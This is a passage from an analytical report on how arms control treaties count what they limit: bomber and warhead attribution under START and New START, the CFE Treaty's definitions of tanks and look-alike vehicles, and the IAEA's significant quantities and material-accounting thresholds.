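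START undercounted bombers without cruise missiles by more. Each counted as one warhead although, according to the Congressional Research Service, it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. A bomber type's group depended on whether it had been flight-tested with long-range nuclear cruise missiles. As long as the United States never tested one from the B-2, for example, every B-2 counted as one warhead.

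### Where the discount came from

The Soviet Union originally wanted every weapon on a bomber to count the same as a warhead on a missile. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, the American negotiator Edward Rowny recalls that the United States refused because its bombers had to get through strong Soviet air defences and its missiles did not.

The two sides came close to a solution at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, during an all-night meeting between Paul Nitze for the United States and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff. In the Soviet record, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), Nitze agreed to limit cruise missiles on bombers but refused to count bombs and short-range missiles. Akhromeyev did not accept that bombers were less destabilising than missiles. He argued that a bomber whose cruise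 missiles could fly 2,500 kilometres was no less capable than an ICBM. He accepted that a bomber with bombs was different from one with cruise missiles, but said both had to go into the common total, "although their count can be different".

Akhromeyev also openly explained that the Soviet Union planned to have far fewer than the 350 bombers Nitze proposed as a maximum, and wanted to use the unfilled places for missile warheads. Any discount for bombers would help the Americans more. The 1990 data support him, since bombers made up 22 percent of the American count and 8 percent of the Soviet one even after the discount.

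According to Rowny, Akhromeyev then offered to count a bomber carrying only bombs as one weapon within the 6,000 limit. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history traces this offer to talks Rowny had held with two Soviet officials a month earlier. His account is not quite consistent, since elsewhere in the interviews he describes his idea as counting all the cruise missiles on a bomber as one warhead. START counted bombers without cruise missiles as one warhead each and those with cruise missiles as ten or eight warheads each.

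The count of one warhead per bomber therefore began as a concession made to reach agreement between a country that had many bombers and a country that had few. The Americans sincerely believed the argument about stability, and Pifer describes special treatment for bombers as a central feature of US arms control policy for some 40 years. But this treatment also favoured the forces that the United States already had.

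### New START: what is actually on each missile

New START, signed in 2010, counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile instead of assigning each missile type a fixed number. Two missiles of the same type could have different counts, and a missile's count could change during the life of the treaty. The treaty did not need a 40 percent rule or a limit on downloading, because a country that took a warhead off a missile subtracted it from the count.

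The change suited the United States. Its navy put different numbers of warheads on different Trident II missiles, and START's rule would have counted eight for each missile. The United States also no longer had to count the warheads it had removed beyond START's downloading limits.

Each country declared its own total and inspectors spot-checked individual missiles, so the negotiators had to decide which objects on the front of a missile counted. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's commentary, explains that decoys and ballast did not count if the missile carried at least one nuclear reentry vehicle. Inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that these objects were not nuclear.

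New START's more accurate count had the disadvantage of leaving out empty places on missiles, which could be reloaded. START had counted those places, so filling them would not have raised its total. Pifer estimated that the United States could use stored warheads to go from 1,550 deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months. He presents this as a useful hedge against Russian cheating, and for the United States it was one. But it gave Russia, whose own missiles were nearly full, a reason to worry about how quickly the American count could become obsolete. New START's limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers and bombers in total restricted how many warheads could be added, but still left room for a large increase.

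### The argument over one warhead per bomber

For bombers, New START kept an attributed value but lowered it to one warhead, even for aircraft with cruise missiles.

The officials who told Kristensen about Russia's refusal to open its bunkers said the United States had wanted to count real bomber loads as well. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) confirms the American position but is less definite about Russia's motives. Russia may have objected to the inspections, and it may also have wanted to keep treating bomber weapons as not deployed, as it had under the Moscow Treaty.

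The official commentary gives a different explanation and does not mention the bunkers. It presents counting one warhead per bomber as a balance between the fact that bombers ordinarily carry no weapons, and so would have counted as zero under the missile rule, and the fact that crews could load weapons from storage. It justifies the low number by noting that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike.

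Kristensen found this unconvincing. He estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads in 2010, of which the new rule would count about 1,650, leaving out about 450. For Russia he estimated 2,600, of which the rule would count about 1,740, leaving out about 860. The 36 bombers at Engels, a Russian base near Saratov, would count as 36 weapons even if the base's bunkers held hundreds. He asked why, if the negotiators had to pick an arbitrary number because the real one was too hard to verify, they had not picked 10, as in START, or 12, which he gave as a medium load.

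The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that whether the rule overcounts or undercounts depends on what "deployed" means. One weapon per bomber is too many if the word means loaded and ready to go, but too few if it includes weapons stored at a bomber base. The Center added that bombers take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled on the way, so extra bomber weapons would not give either side much of an advantage. The United States could still count Russia's bombers by satellite, and it had learned a lot about what they could carry during 15 years of START.

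*US Drops Below New START Warhead Limit For The First Time* (Kristensen, 2015) compares the official totals with the warheads actually on missiles. The United States had 1,538 warheads under the treaty's rules but only about 1,450 on its missiles. Russia had 1,648 under the rules and about 1,590 on its missiles. The differences, about 88 and 58, came from bombers, which the treaty counted even though they had no nuclear weapons on board. The bomber rule therefore added almost 150 warheads to the two countries' combined total compared with the warheads actually on board, although it left out 1,310 under a different definition.

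The 2010 estimate also depends on storage practices, because the American figure of 450 covers only weapons at bomber bases. The United States had counted those weapons toward the Moscow Treaty's limit, so it had spent about five years moving many of them to central storage. New START removed that incentive by counting each bomber as one warhead, wherever its weapons were stored. The figures of 450 and 860 are therefore weak evidence that the rule favoured Russia. The Center thought any advantage went to the United States, because it had more nuclear bombers.

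Bombers are slower than missiles, which is a reasonable defence of some discount. This argument is harder to apply to a treaty with a single warhead limit, because a country can use the allowance it saves on bombers for missiles. By Ford's count, the United States had 60 nuclear-capable B-52s and B-2s in 2010. Counted at 12 warheads each, they would have used 720 of the 1,550 warheads New START allowed, leaving 830 for missiles. New START counted them at one each, which left 1,490. START's sublimit of 4,900 missile warheads stopped a country from using its whole bomber discount in this way, but New START had no sublimits.

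New START also dropped START's maximum number of cruise missiles per bomber. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* argued that Russia could therefore legally deploy hundreds of warheads above the 1,550 limit, and even more if it built a new bomber with a larger load. This reading of the rule is correct, and the number of uncounted weapons is in line with Kristensen's. But Kristensen wanted quick ratification and deeper cuts afterwards, while Heritage treated the rule as one of the treaty's defects.

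None of the official reasons explains why each bomber had to count as exactly one warhead. Counting the weapons on board would give zero, counting those in the bunkers would give something like 12, and the argument about speed only supports a lower number than for a missile. One is the smallest whole number that still adds a bomber to the warhead total, and START had already used it for bombers without cruise missiles.

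### One force under each rule

A hypothetical American force shows how much the choice of rule matters. It has 200 ICBMs that carry one warhead each, though START counts three, and 200 submarine-launched missiles that carry four each, though START counts eight. It also has 60 bombers that can carry 20 cruise missiles each and 20 other bombers that can carry 16 bombs each.

| | Number | START | New START | Missile loads plus full bombers |
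|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 200 | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Submarine missiles | 200 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Cruise-missile bombers | 60 | 600 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Other bombers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 320 |
| Total | 480 | 2,820 | 1,080 | 2,520 |

On an ordinary day, the bombers are empty and the country has 1,000 warheads in place, which is close to New START's total of 1,080. START's total of 2,820 is closer to the 2,520 that the country could deliver if it filled its bombers and left its missiles unchanged, but only because it overcounts the missile warheads by 1,200 and undercounts the bomber weapons by 900, and these errors largely offset each other.

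Downloading would have lowered the START total. If the ICBMs are Minuteman IIIs, the country could reduce them from three warheads to one each and subtract 400. For the submarine missiles, the 500-warhead limit restricts the reduction. If all the submarines operate from bases on one ocean, every missile must have the same number, so the country can take off at most two each and subtract another 400. The total falls to 2,020, which is below the 2,520 instead of above it, without any change in what the missiles actually carry.

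Suppose the country puts warheads back on its missiles. Before any downloading, START's total stays at 2,820 however many it reloads, because the count already includes them. New START's total rises by one for each warhead, so the country can add 470 before it reaches the limit of 1,550. Filling every place would bring the total to 2,280, well over the limit. New START's total therefore reflects reloading, while START's does not, provided that inspectors have a reasonable chance of catching a false declaration under New START.

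START's rule reflects changes in bomber forces better than New START's does. Suppose the country replaces 50 of its submarine missiles with 50 more cruise-missile bombers, so it still has 480 missiles and bombers. The number of weapons it could deliver with full bombers rises from 2,520 to 3,320. Its START total also rises, though only from 2,820 to 2,920, while its New START total falls from 1,080 to 930. A government looking only at the New START total would think that the force had shrunk.

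Neither country did anything like this. Bombers are expensive and easy to see, and each one counts toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2015 the United States was still 62 above that limit, and its air force had begun removing the nuclear equipment from 42 of its B-52s, 30 of them in operational service.

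## Defining the item: tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty counts each tank, gun or aircraft as one, so its negotiators did not face the hard part of START, which was deciding how many warheads each missile or bomber should add to the count. Instead, they had to define a tank in terms that 22 countries could apply to tens of thousands of machines.

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, spent about 15 years trying to limit the number of soldiers in Europe. Those talks ended in February 1989 without producing verifiable limits, according to a State Department report that President George Bush sent to the US Senate with the CFE Treaty (*Letter of Transmittal*, 1991). New talks opened in Vienna a month later. Their most urgent aim was to remove any country's ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive. Both require heavy equipment,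 so the negotiators limited five categories of it and left soldiers to later talks.

The treaty divided its parties into two groups, the 16 members of NATO and the 6 remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, and gave both groups the same limits.

| Category | Limit for each group | Limit for any one country | Warsaw Pact, November 1990 | NATO, November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
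| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

The limit for any one country was about a third of what the two groups could have together. In practice it affected only the Soviet Union, which declared 20,694 tanks when it signed.

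The treaty also set limits within these totals. Each group could keep at most 16,500 of its 20,000 tanks in active units and had to put the rest in designated storage sites. In the central zone, which ran from the Low Countries through Germany to Poland and Hungary, each group could have only 7,500 tanks in active units. The negotiators set no zone limits for aircraft and helicopters, because these move too easily for anyone to check such limits.

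### Definitions with numbers in them

Article II defines a battle tank first by its purpose and then by its measurements. A tank is an armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, good cross-country mobility and strong protection, "not designed and equipped primarily to transport combat troops". It runs on tracks, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a "360-degree traverse gun" with a calibre of at least 75 millimetres. The traverse requirement excludes vehicles with guns fixed in the hull. The ISU-152, a Soviet assault gun from the Second World War, weighs much more than 16.5 tonnes but counts as an armoured combat vehicle because its gun does not turn all the way round.

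Unladen weight leaves out fuel, ammunition, crew, spare parts and removable armour, so a vehicle's weight under the treaty does not change from day to day. The Washington Naval Treaty's standard displacement similarly gave each ship a single fixed weight.

The other ground vehicles fall into three classes, which together make up the armoured combat vehicles.

| Class | Carries an infantry squad | Gun | Minimum unladen weight |
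|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured personnel carrier | Yes | As a rule, under 20 mm | None |
| Armoured infantry fighting vehicle | Yes | Cannon of at least 20 mm | None |
| Heavy armament combat vehicle | No | Direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm | 6 tonnes |

A country could not gain much by building a tank slightly too light for the definition. A 16-tonne vehicle with a tank's gun would count as a heavy armament combat vehicle, and each group could have only 1,500 of those. Each group could also have at most 18,000 infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles combined. If a group used its full allowance of 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, at least 12,000 therefore had to be personnel carriers, which are less useful for attacking.

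Artillery means guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers with a calibre of at least 100 millimetres that mainly fire at targets the crew cannot see, which is called indirect fire. Anti-tank guns do not count because they fire directly. The Soviet Union had a 100-millimetre anti-tank gun that could also fire indirectly, though not accurately, and the negotiators agreed to leave it out. Any future large-calibre direct-fire gun that is also effective at indirect fire would count.

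The definitions of aircraft have no numerical thresholds. A combat aircraft has fixed or variable-geometry wings and is "armed and equipped to engage targets". Reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions of these aircraft also count, but basic trainers do not. An attack helicopter can use guided weapons and has an integrated system for aiming and firing them. A helicopter armed only with guns and unguided rockets is a combat support helicopter, which the treaty does not limit.

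The negotiators expected weapons to change. They knew Italy was developing the Centauro, a tank-like vehicle on wheels, so they added a clause that counts new wheeled vehicles as tanks if they meet the other criteria. They also decided that the description of a tank's purpose takes precedence over the measurements. The White House commentary gives the example of a future vehicle that does a tank's job with a better gun that is smaller than 75 millimetres. The Joint Consultative Group, a committee of all the parties, could change the measurements to include it. But the group decides by consensus, so the country that owned the vehicle could block the change.

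### Matching a vehicle to a list

The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) mostly removes the need for inspectors to weigh a tank or find out what its designers intended, neither of which is easy in a vehicle park. It names the types in each category that were in service when the treaty was signed. The listed tanks include the American M-1, the German Leopard 2 and the Soviet T-72. A deeming clause adds that all models and versions of a listed type "shall be deemed to be battle tanks of that type".

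*Article XXII*, a later part of the US government's commentary, calls this the "type rule". The list has a single entry for the M-60, which covers the M-60A1, the M-60A3 and every other version. The negotiators applied the weight and calibre tests when they drew up the list, so an inspector only has to recognise an M-60.

To help inspectors, the parties exchanged photographs of each type from the side, the front and above. The protocol specifies black-and-white prints of 13 by 18 centimetres, in which the vehicle fills at least 80 percent of the frame's height or width and stands beside a measuring pole marked in half-metres. Each country also supplied technical data, such as a tank's weight and gun calibre. Agreeing to the lists did not mean that the other parties accepted these data as correct.

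When a new type or version enters service in the treaty area, its owner must notify the other parties and send photographs. The parties must begin updating the lists within 60 days. An update does not count as an amendment, so it does not need ratification by every country. Adding new versions of familiar weapons to the lists is therefore much easier than changing the definitions to cover unfamiliar ones.

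The lists work less well for aircraft whose role depends on their equipment. They classify the Alpha Jet A as a combat aircraft and the Alpha Jet E as a trainer. Some helicopters, including the Soviet Mi-8 and the German BO-105, are listed as both attack and combat support. Their owner declares which kind each one is, and inspectors may look inside those declared as combat support.

### Look-alikes and the MT-LB

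Armies build command posts, radio vehicles and repair vehicles on the same chassis as their troop carriers. These vehicles can be hard to tell from the carriers at a distance. The treaty calls such a vehicle a look-alike if it has no gun of 20 millimetres or more and is built so that it cannot carry an infantry squad. Look-alikes do not count toward the limits, but countries must report them.

A country cannot just declare a vehicle to be a look-alike, because the protocol also lists look-alikes by name. For example, the only version of the Soviet BTR-40 personnel carrier on that list is the BTR-40 CP, so every other BTR-40 counts, even if it cannot carry troops. The rule may overcount personnel carriers, but it prevents countries from making up exemptions for individual vehicles.

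The list of look-alikes includes about twenty versions each of the American M113 and the Soviet BTR-60. Some of these vehicles are dangerous in battle, yet they fall outside the treaty's limits. M113s with TOW or Milan anti-tank missiles are look-alikes because a missile launcher is not a gun and the vehicles do not carry a squad. An M113 with a 107-millimetre mortar counts as artillery, but one with an 81-millimetre mortar is not counted in any category.

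Photographs of look-alikes must show the interior, including the feature that makes the vehicle a look-alike. Under the inspection rules, reproduced in *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, inspectors can have the doors or hatches opened and look in from outside, though the owner may cover sensitive equipment. The only judgement inspectors still have to make is whether a squad could ride in the vehicle.

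The most difficult case was the MT-LB, a light tracked armoured vehicle. Eastern European armies used it as a personnel carrier, as did Soviet units in the far north, because it moves well over snow and ice. Most Soviet MT-LBs, however, towed anti-tank guns that the treaty did not limit. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the MT-LB out of the treaty. The two sides eventually agreed that an MT-LB would count as a personnel carrier unless its owner had removed the infantry seats on the left side and welded ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. A vehicle modified in this way became an MT-LB-AT, which is on the look-alike list.

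The Soviet Union reported 10,200 MT-LBs and said that all but 1,300 were already look-alikes when it signed the treaty. If those 8,900 look-alikes had counted as armoured combat vehicles, they would have taken up almost 45 percent of the 20,000 that one country could have. The American commentary defends the bargain by arguing that the modification removes the MT-LB's capacity to carry troops as effectively as the changes made to many NATO look-alikes do. Elsewhere it says only that the modification reduces the number of troops the vehicle can carry. The change was at least visible through an open hatch, and an army would need some time and a workshop to reverse it on thousands of vehicles.

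Disputes about look-alikes continued for decades. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) accuses Russia of failing to declare some look-alikes, and of first reporting some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and then not reporting them at all. It also objects to Russia designating some armoured vehicles as "ambulances". The treaty exempts ambulances based on personnel carriers from both categories because the Geneva Convention gives ambulances special protection, so a vehicle with that label is neither counted nor listed as a look-alike. Armenia apparently failed to declare some look-alikes based on the MT-LBu, a related vehicle.

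The second accusation against Russia seems to concern the BRM-1K, a reconnaissance vehicle based on the BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle. According to a US diplomatic cable about data for 2009, reproduced by the news site Scoop, Russia left the BRM-1K out of a separate exchange of military data, while every other owner declared it as an infantry fighting vehicle. Russia would have a case under the definitions alone, because the BRM-1K carries a scouting crew instead of an infantry squad and its 73-millimetre gun is just too small for a heavy armament combat vehicle. But the protocol lists the BRM-1 with the BMP-1, and the only BRM-1 on the look-alike list is a version marked KSh. The list therefore settles how to count the BRM-1K, although it could not make Russia report the vehicles.

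### What Article III leaves out

Article III counts all tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in the treaty area, with seven exceptions. An item does not count while a factory is building or testing it, while its owner uses it only for research and development, or if it belongs to a historical collection. Items awaiting export, decommissioned items awaiting disposal and items that cross the treaty area within seven days do not count either.

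The seventh exception is for internal security forces, such as armed police. It covers their armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters, but not their tanks, artillery or combat aircraft. A country can leave out at most 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles this way.

A country could use any of these exceptions to hide weapons, so an exemption must also be consistent with the country's "normal practices". *Article III*, the commentary on these rules, gives the example of a country that has kept about 50 tanks for research for years and then declares 500. The other parties could object that this breaks the rule. But a country has to explain an unusually high number only if it has reported one in more than two successive annual exchanges and another party asks. It could therefore exploit an exception for two years before it had to explain.

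The treaty also exempts up to 100 Soviet Mi-24 helicopters equipped for reconnaissance and similar tasks, and a separate political declaration exempts land-based naval aircraft.

### The naval infantry dispute

The first major dispute over Article III began on 18 November 1990, when the parties exchanged data on their forces the day before signing the treaty in Paris. The Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 items in organisations that Moscow said the treaty did not cover. The omitted items included equipment from a new coastal defence force and from three army divisions that the Soviet high command had transferred to the naval infantry, the Soviet equivalent of marines.

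In February 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count some of these items, mainly those held by a paramilitary training organisation, but still left out almost 5,500.

| Organisation | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Treatment in the 1991 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Offset by cuts elsewhere |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Offset by cuts elsewhere |
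| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Capped but not counted |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | Counted |

The other 21 parties rejected the Soviet position. In the American view, Article III counts equipment anywhere in the treaty area, whichever organisation owns it, and a country that claims an exemption has to prove that it applies. The separate declaration on naval aircraft supports this reading, because it would have been unnecessary if all naval equipment were already exempt.

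The disputed tanks came to only 7 percent of the 13,300 that the Soviet Union could keep, but the principle behind the Soviet claim was more dangerous than the number of tanks involved. If a transfer to the navy removed a tank from the count, any country with a navy could exempt a whole division by putting it under naval command, without moving a vehicle.

The United States refused to proceed with ratification. The Soviet General Staff strongly opposed counting the equipment, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, but in May 1991 President Gorbachev sent its chief, General Moiseyev, to Washington with orders not to return until he resolved the problem.

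The parties settled the dispute through legally binding statements made in Vienna on 14 June 1991. *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*, the American commentary on them, explains that neither side had to give up its interpretation of Article III. The drafters invented the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories" to describe the disputed equipment without deciding whether the treaty limited it.

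The Soviet Union kept the equipment in its naval infantry and coastal defence forces but promised not to exceed the existing numbers. In return, it had to remove the same number of items from its other forces: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. Half the tanks were to be destroyed or converted west of the Urals, and the Soviet negotiators agreed to round this number up from 466.5 to 467.

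The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the Soviet Union's land-based nuclear missiles, kept 1,701 personnel carriers outside the count under the exception for internal security. The Americans accepted this partly because they worried about the security of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country became unstable.

The offset for armoured vehicles was weaker than it looked, because the Soviet Union could meet 753 of the 1,725 reductions (44 percent) by converting MT-LBs into look-alikes, which required only new ammunition racks and fewer seats. The most valuable part of the settlement was the rule that, from then on, all land-based equipment in the five categories would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the treaty or an associated document made an exception.

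### What the definitions missed

The CFE Treaty did not count tanks beyond the Urals. The Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks west of the mountains in July 1988 and declared 20,694 in November 1990. It had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000, but by its own account it had sent about 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. Moving the tanks was legal, and it made a surprise attack on Western Europe harder because they would have had to come back by rail, but it did not make the Soviet army smaller.

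The treaty also fixed the members of each group by name, so when Poland joined NATO in 1999, its tanks still counted in the same group as Russia's. In a statement published by the OSCE, Europe's main regional security organisation, Russia later argued that NATO's enlargement had repeatedly let the alliance get around the group limits, and listed this among its reasons for leaving the treaty. Adam Daniel Rotfeld had already written in a preface for SIPRI (1991), a peace research institute in Stockholm, that political change had made the treaty's numbers less relevant, though he expected its verification system to remain important.

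Within each category, the treaty counted every item equally, whatever its quality. The protocol's list of tanks includes both the M-1 and the T-34, a Soviet design from the Second World War. A country could replace old tanks with better ones without changing its total, and a tank that no longer ran still counted until its owner formally disposed of it. Euromaidan Press, summarising a *Forbes* article, reports that more than 2,300 old Russian armoured personnel carriers are still in storage, many of them in poor condition and difficult to return to service. A count of hulls would treat them all as equal to working vehicles.

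The treaty did not measure how well crews were trained, how much ammunition they had or whether trucks could bring them fuel. These affect the outcome of an offensive at least as much as a few hundred extra tanks, but they are hard to define and can change within months, whereas a shortage of tanks takes years to correct. Counting equipment was a reasonable choice for a treaty whose main purpose was to prevent a surprise attack by massed armour.

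The CFE Treaty's choice of items is less suited to the war in Ukraine. The American Foreign Policy Council, summarising a December 2025 report, says that aerial drones and other unmanned systems dominate the war and that tanks have not played a major role. Russia has lost more than 4,000 tanks there, but it apparently still plans to build or refurbish 2,600 by 2036 because it considers them vital for a larger war.

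The treaty's definition of a combat aircraft does not mention a pilot, so a large armed drone with fixed wings would arguably count as one, like an F-15. The definition is harder to apply to a small drone that flies into its target and explodes, since it could be an aircraft or a kind of missile. If all such drones counted, an army that used thousands of these cheap weapons would soon exceed the limit of 6,800 combat aircraft, but if none did, the treaty would leave out some of the most important weapons in the war.

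## Setting a threshold that matters: the IAEA's significant quantities

Inspectors under the CFE Treaty could count tanks exactly because tanks are separate objects. Plutonium in a factory is harder to account for. Much of it is liquid or powder, some sticks to pipes or ends up in waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong. The IAEA's inspectors therefore look for losses of at least a significant quantity, the approximate amount from which somebody might make a bomb.

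The IAEA (2022) lists the significant quantities in its safeguards glossary. They include the material a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing, so they are larger than the amount in a finished weapon.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| High-enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
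| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction more easily than the other isotopes, or varieties, found in natural uranium. It makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and enrichment plants raise that share. Only the uranium-235 counts toward the thresholds for enriched uranium, so 100 kg of uranium enriched to 50 percent makes two significant quantities. The IAEA calls the first three materials in the table direct-use materials, because a weapon could use them without further enrichment or time in a reactor.

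The significant quantities are planning figures, not legal limits, and the glossary that lists them has no legal status. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, on all their peaceful nuclear material. Such a country may own thousands of significant quantities if it declares them, but it may not divert any amount to a weapon. Diverting 7 kg of plutonium would violate the treaty even though the significant quantity is 8 kg. Inspectors of AI chips might also need planning figures of this kind.

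### Four numbers from 1977

The model for NPT safeguards agreements gives inspectors the objective of detecting the diversion of significant quantities in time, but it does not define "significant" or "in time". According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005), the IAEA left the definitions to an advisory group of technical experts, which in 1977 proposed numbers for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability.

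A goal of detecting 8 kg means little without the other three numbers, which set how soon inspectors must detect it, how reliably, and how often they may suspect an innocent operator. The group settled on a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*). It offered all its figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

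The IAEA traced these weights to a 1967 United Nations report. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.1 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is about enough to build a similar bomb even if a quarter of the material is lost during production.

The detection time depends on the conversion time, or how long a country would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. In estimating the conversion time, the IAEA assumes that the country has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. The agency used these estimates to set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

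| Starting material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds, fresh fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

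These goals largely determine how often inspectors visit. A store with a significant quantity of separated plutonium needs a check about once a month, while a store of low-enriched uranium needs one a year. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes an exception. Where the IAEA has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, the goal for used fuel can be a year instead of three months. Used fuel is of little use for a bomb without a plant to extract the plutonium, and such a country probably has no secret plant.

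Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal is about right. He estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. That makes the one-month goal hard to explain, because a country could finish the parts almost three weeks before inspectors were due to notice that metal was missing. Even a week's warning would be too short for the IAEA to write a report, for its board to refer the matter to the UN Security Council and for diplomats to apply pressure. He adds that inspections are less frequent than the goals require, because the agency is short of money and member countries resist them.

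His argument is strong against the claim that safeguards on separated plutonium give timely warning, but weaker against the claim that they deter, which is their other purpose in the model agreement. A government that expects to be caught within a month may decide not to start, even if nobody could stop it in that month.

### Material unaccounted for

To find out whether a plant has lost anything, its operator compares the material that should be there according to the books with the material that is there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

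MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium. It receives 8,000 kg in used fuel, ships out 7,900 kg and finds 260 kg when it stops operating to take inventory. Its MUF is 200 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 260 = 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

The missing 40 kg might be in the pipes or the waste, or somebody might have stolen it. It might also never have existed, if the operator slightly overestimated the plutonium in the used fuel. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in a store of sealed containers, and any other figure calls for an investigation. It is almost never zero in a plant that handles loose material, and it can be negative.

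Inspectors must therefore compare the MUF with the likely measurement error. When a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its material balance, the IAEA expects this error to have a standard deviation of about 1 percent, which is 80 kg on 8,000 kg. Inspectors can use this figure to calculate the smallest loss they can reliably detect, in two steps.

1. If nothing is missing, the MUF should exceed the alarm level only 5 percent of the time. For normally distributed errors, this puts the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg.
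2. If exactly 132 kg is missing, errors will push the measured figure below the alarm half the time. To raise the chance of an alarm to 95 percent, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, at 3.29 standard deviations, or 263 kg.

That is 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same calculation in 1990 for Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant then planned in northern Japan, and got 246 kg. Fifteen years later, Lyman found that the expected uncertainty was still 1 percent, and the 2022 glossary has the same figure.

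Better instruments would lower the detectable loss, but not to one significant quantity. With an uncertainty of 0.3 percent, the standard deviation would be 24 kg and the reliably detectable loss 79 kg, nearly ten significant quantities. The alarm threshold would be 39.5 kg, so the 40 kg in the example would just exceed it. To detect a loss of 8 kg from an annual balance, the plant would need an uncertainty of 0.03 percent, about a thirtieth of the standard.

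Smaller losses occasionally trigger the alarm too. If somebody took 8 kg from the plant with 1 percent uncertainty, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody had taken anything.

Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, suggests tolerating more false alarms, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001. This would help less than he implies. If the IAEA accepted a false alarm rate of 20 percent, the smallest loss it could reliably detect would fall only from 263 kg to 199 kg, still far above the goal. One honest plant in five would come under suspicion every year.

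For a time the IAEA dealt with the problem by using a second, looser goal for such plants, based on what their instruments could detect. This goal was realistic, but it no longer had much to do with how much plutonium a bomb needs. The agency's revised inspection criteria of 1991 did not include it. Some saw this as a return to stricter standards, while Lyman suspects it helped to hide how poor the accounting was.

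### Shortfalls in practice

Lyman describes several cases in which operators could not account for large amounts of plutonium for years. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. The operator had an instrument for measuring the stuck powder from outside, but its uncertainty was about 15 percent, or 10 kg. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the instrument could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity.

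The IAEA asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. Cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that the amount of material unaccounted for was below 10 kg.

Japan admitted in 2003 that the plutonium measured at the reprocessing plant on the same site since 1977 was 206 kg less than the power stations estimated they had sent. A few months later it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anybody could know these figures so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

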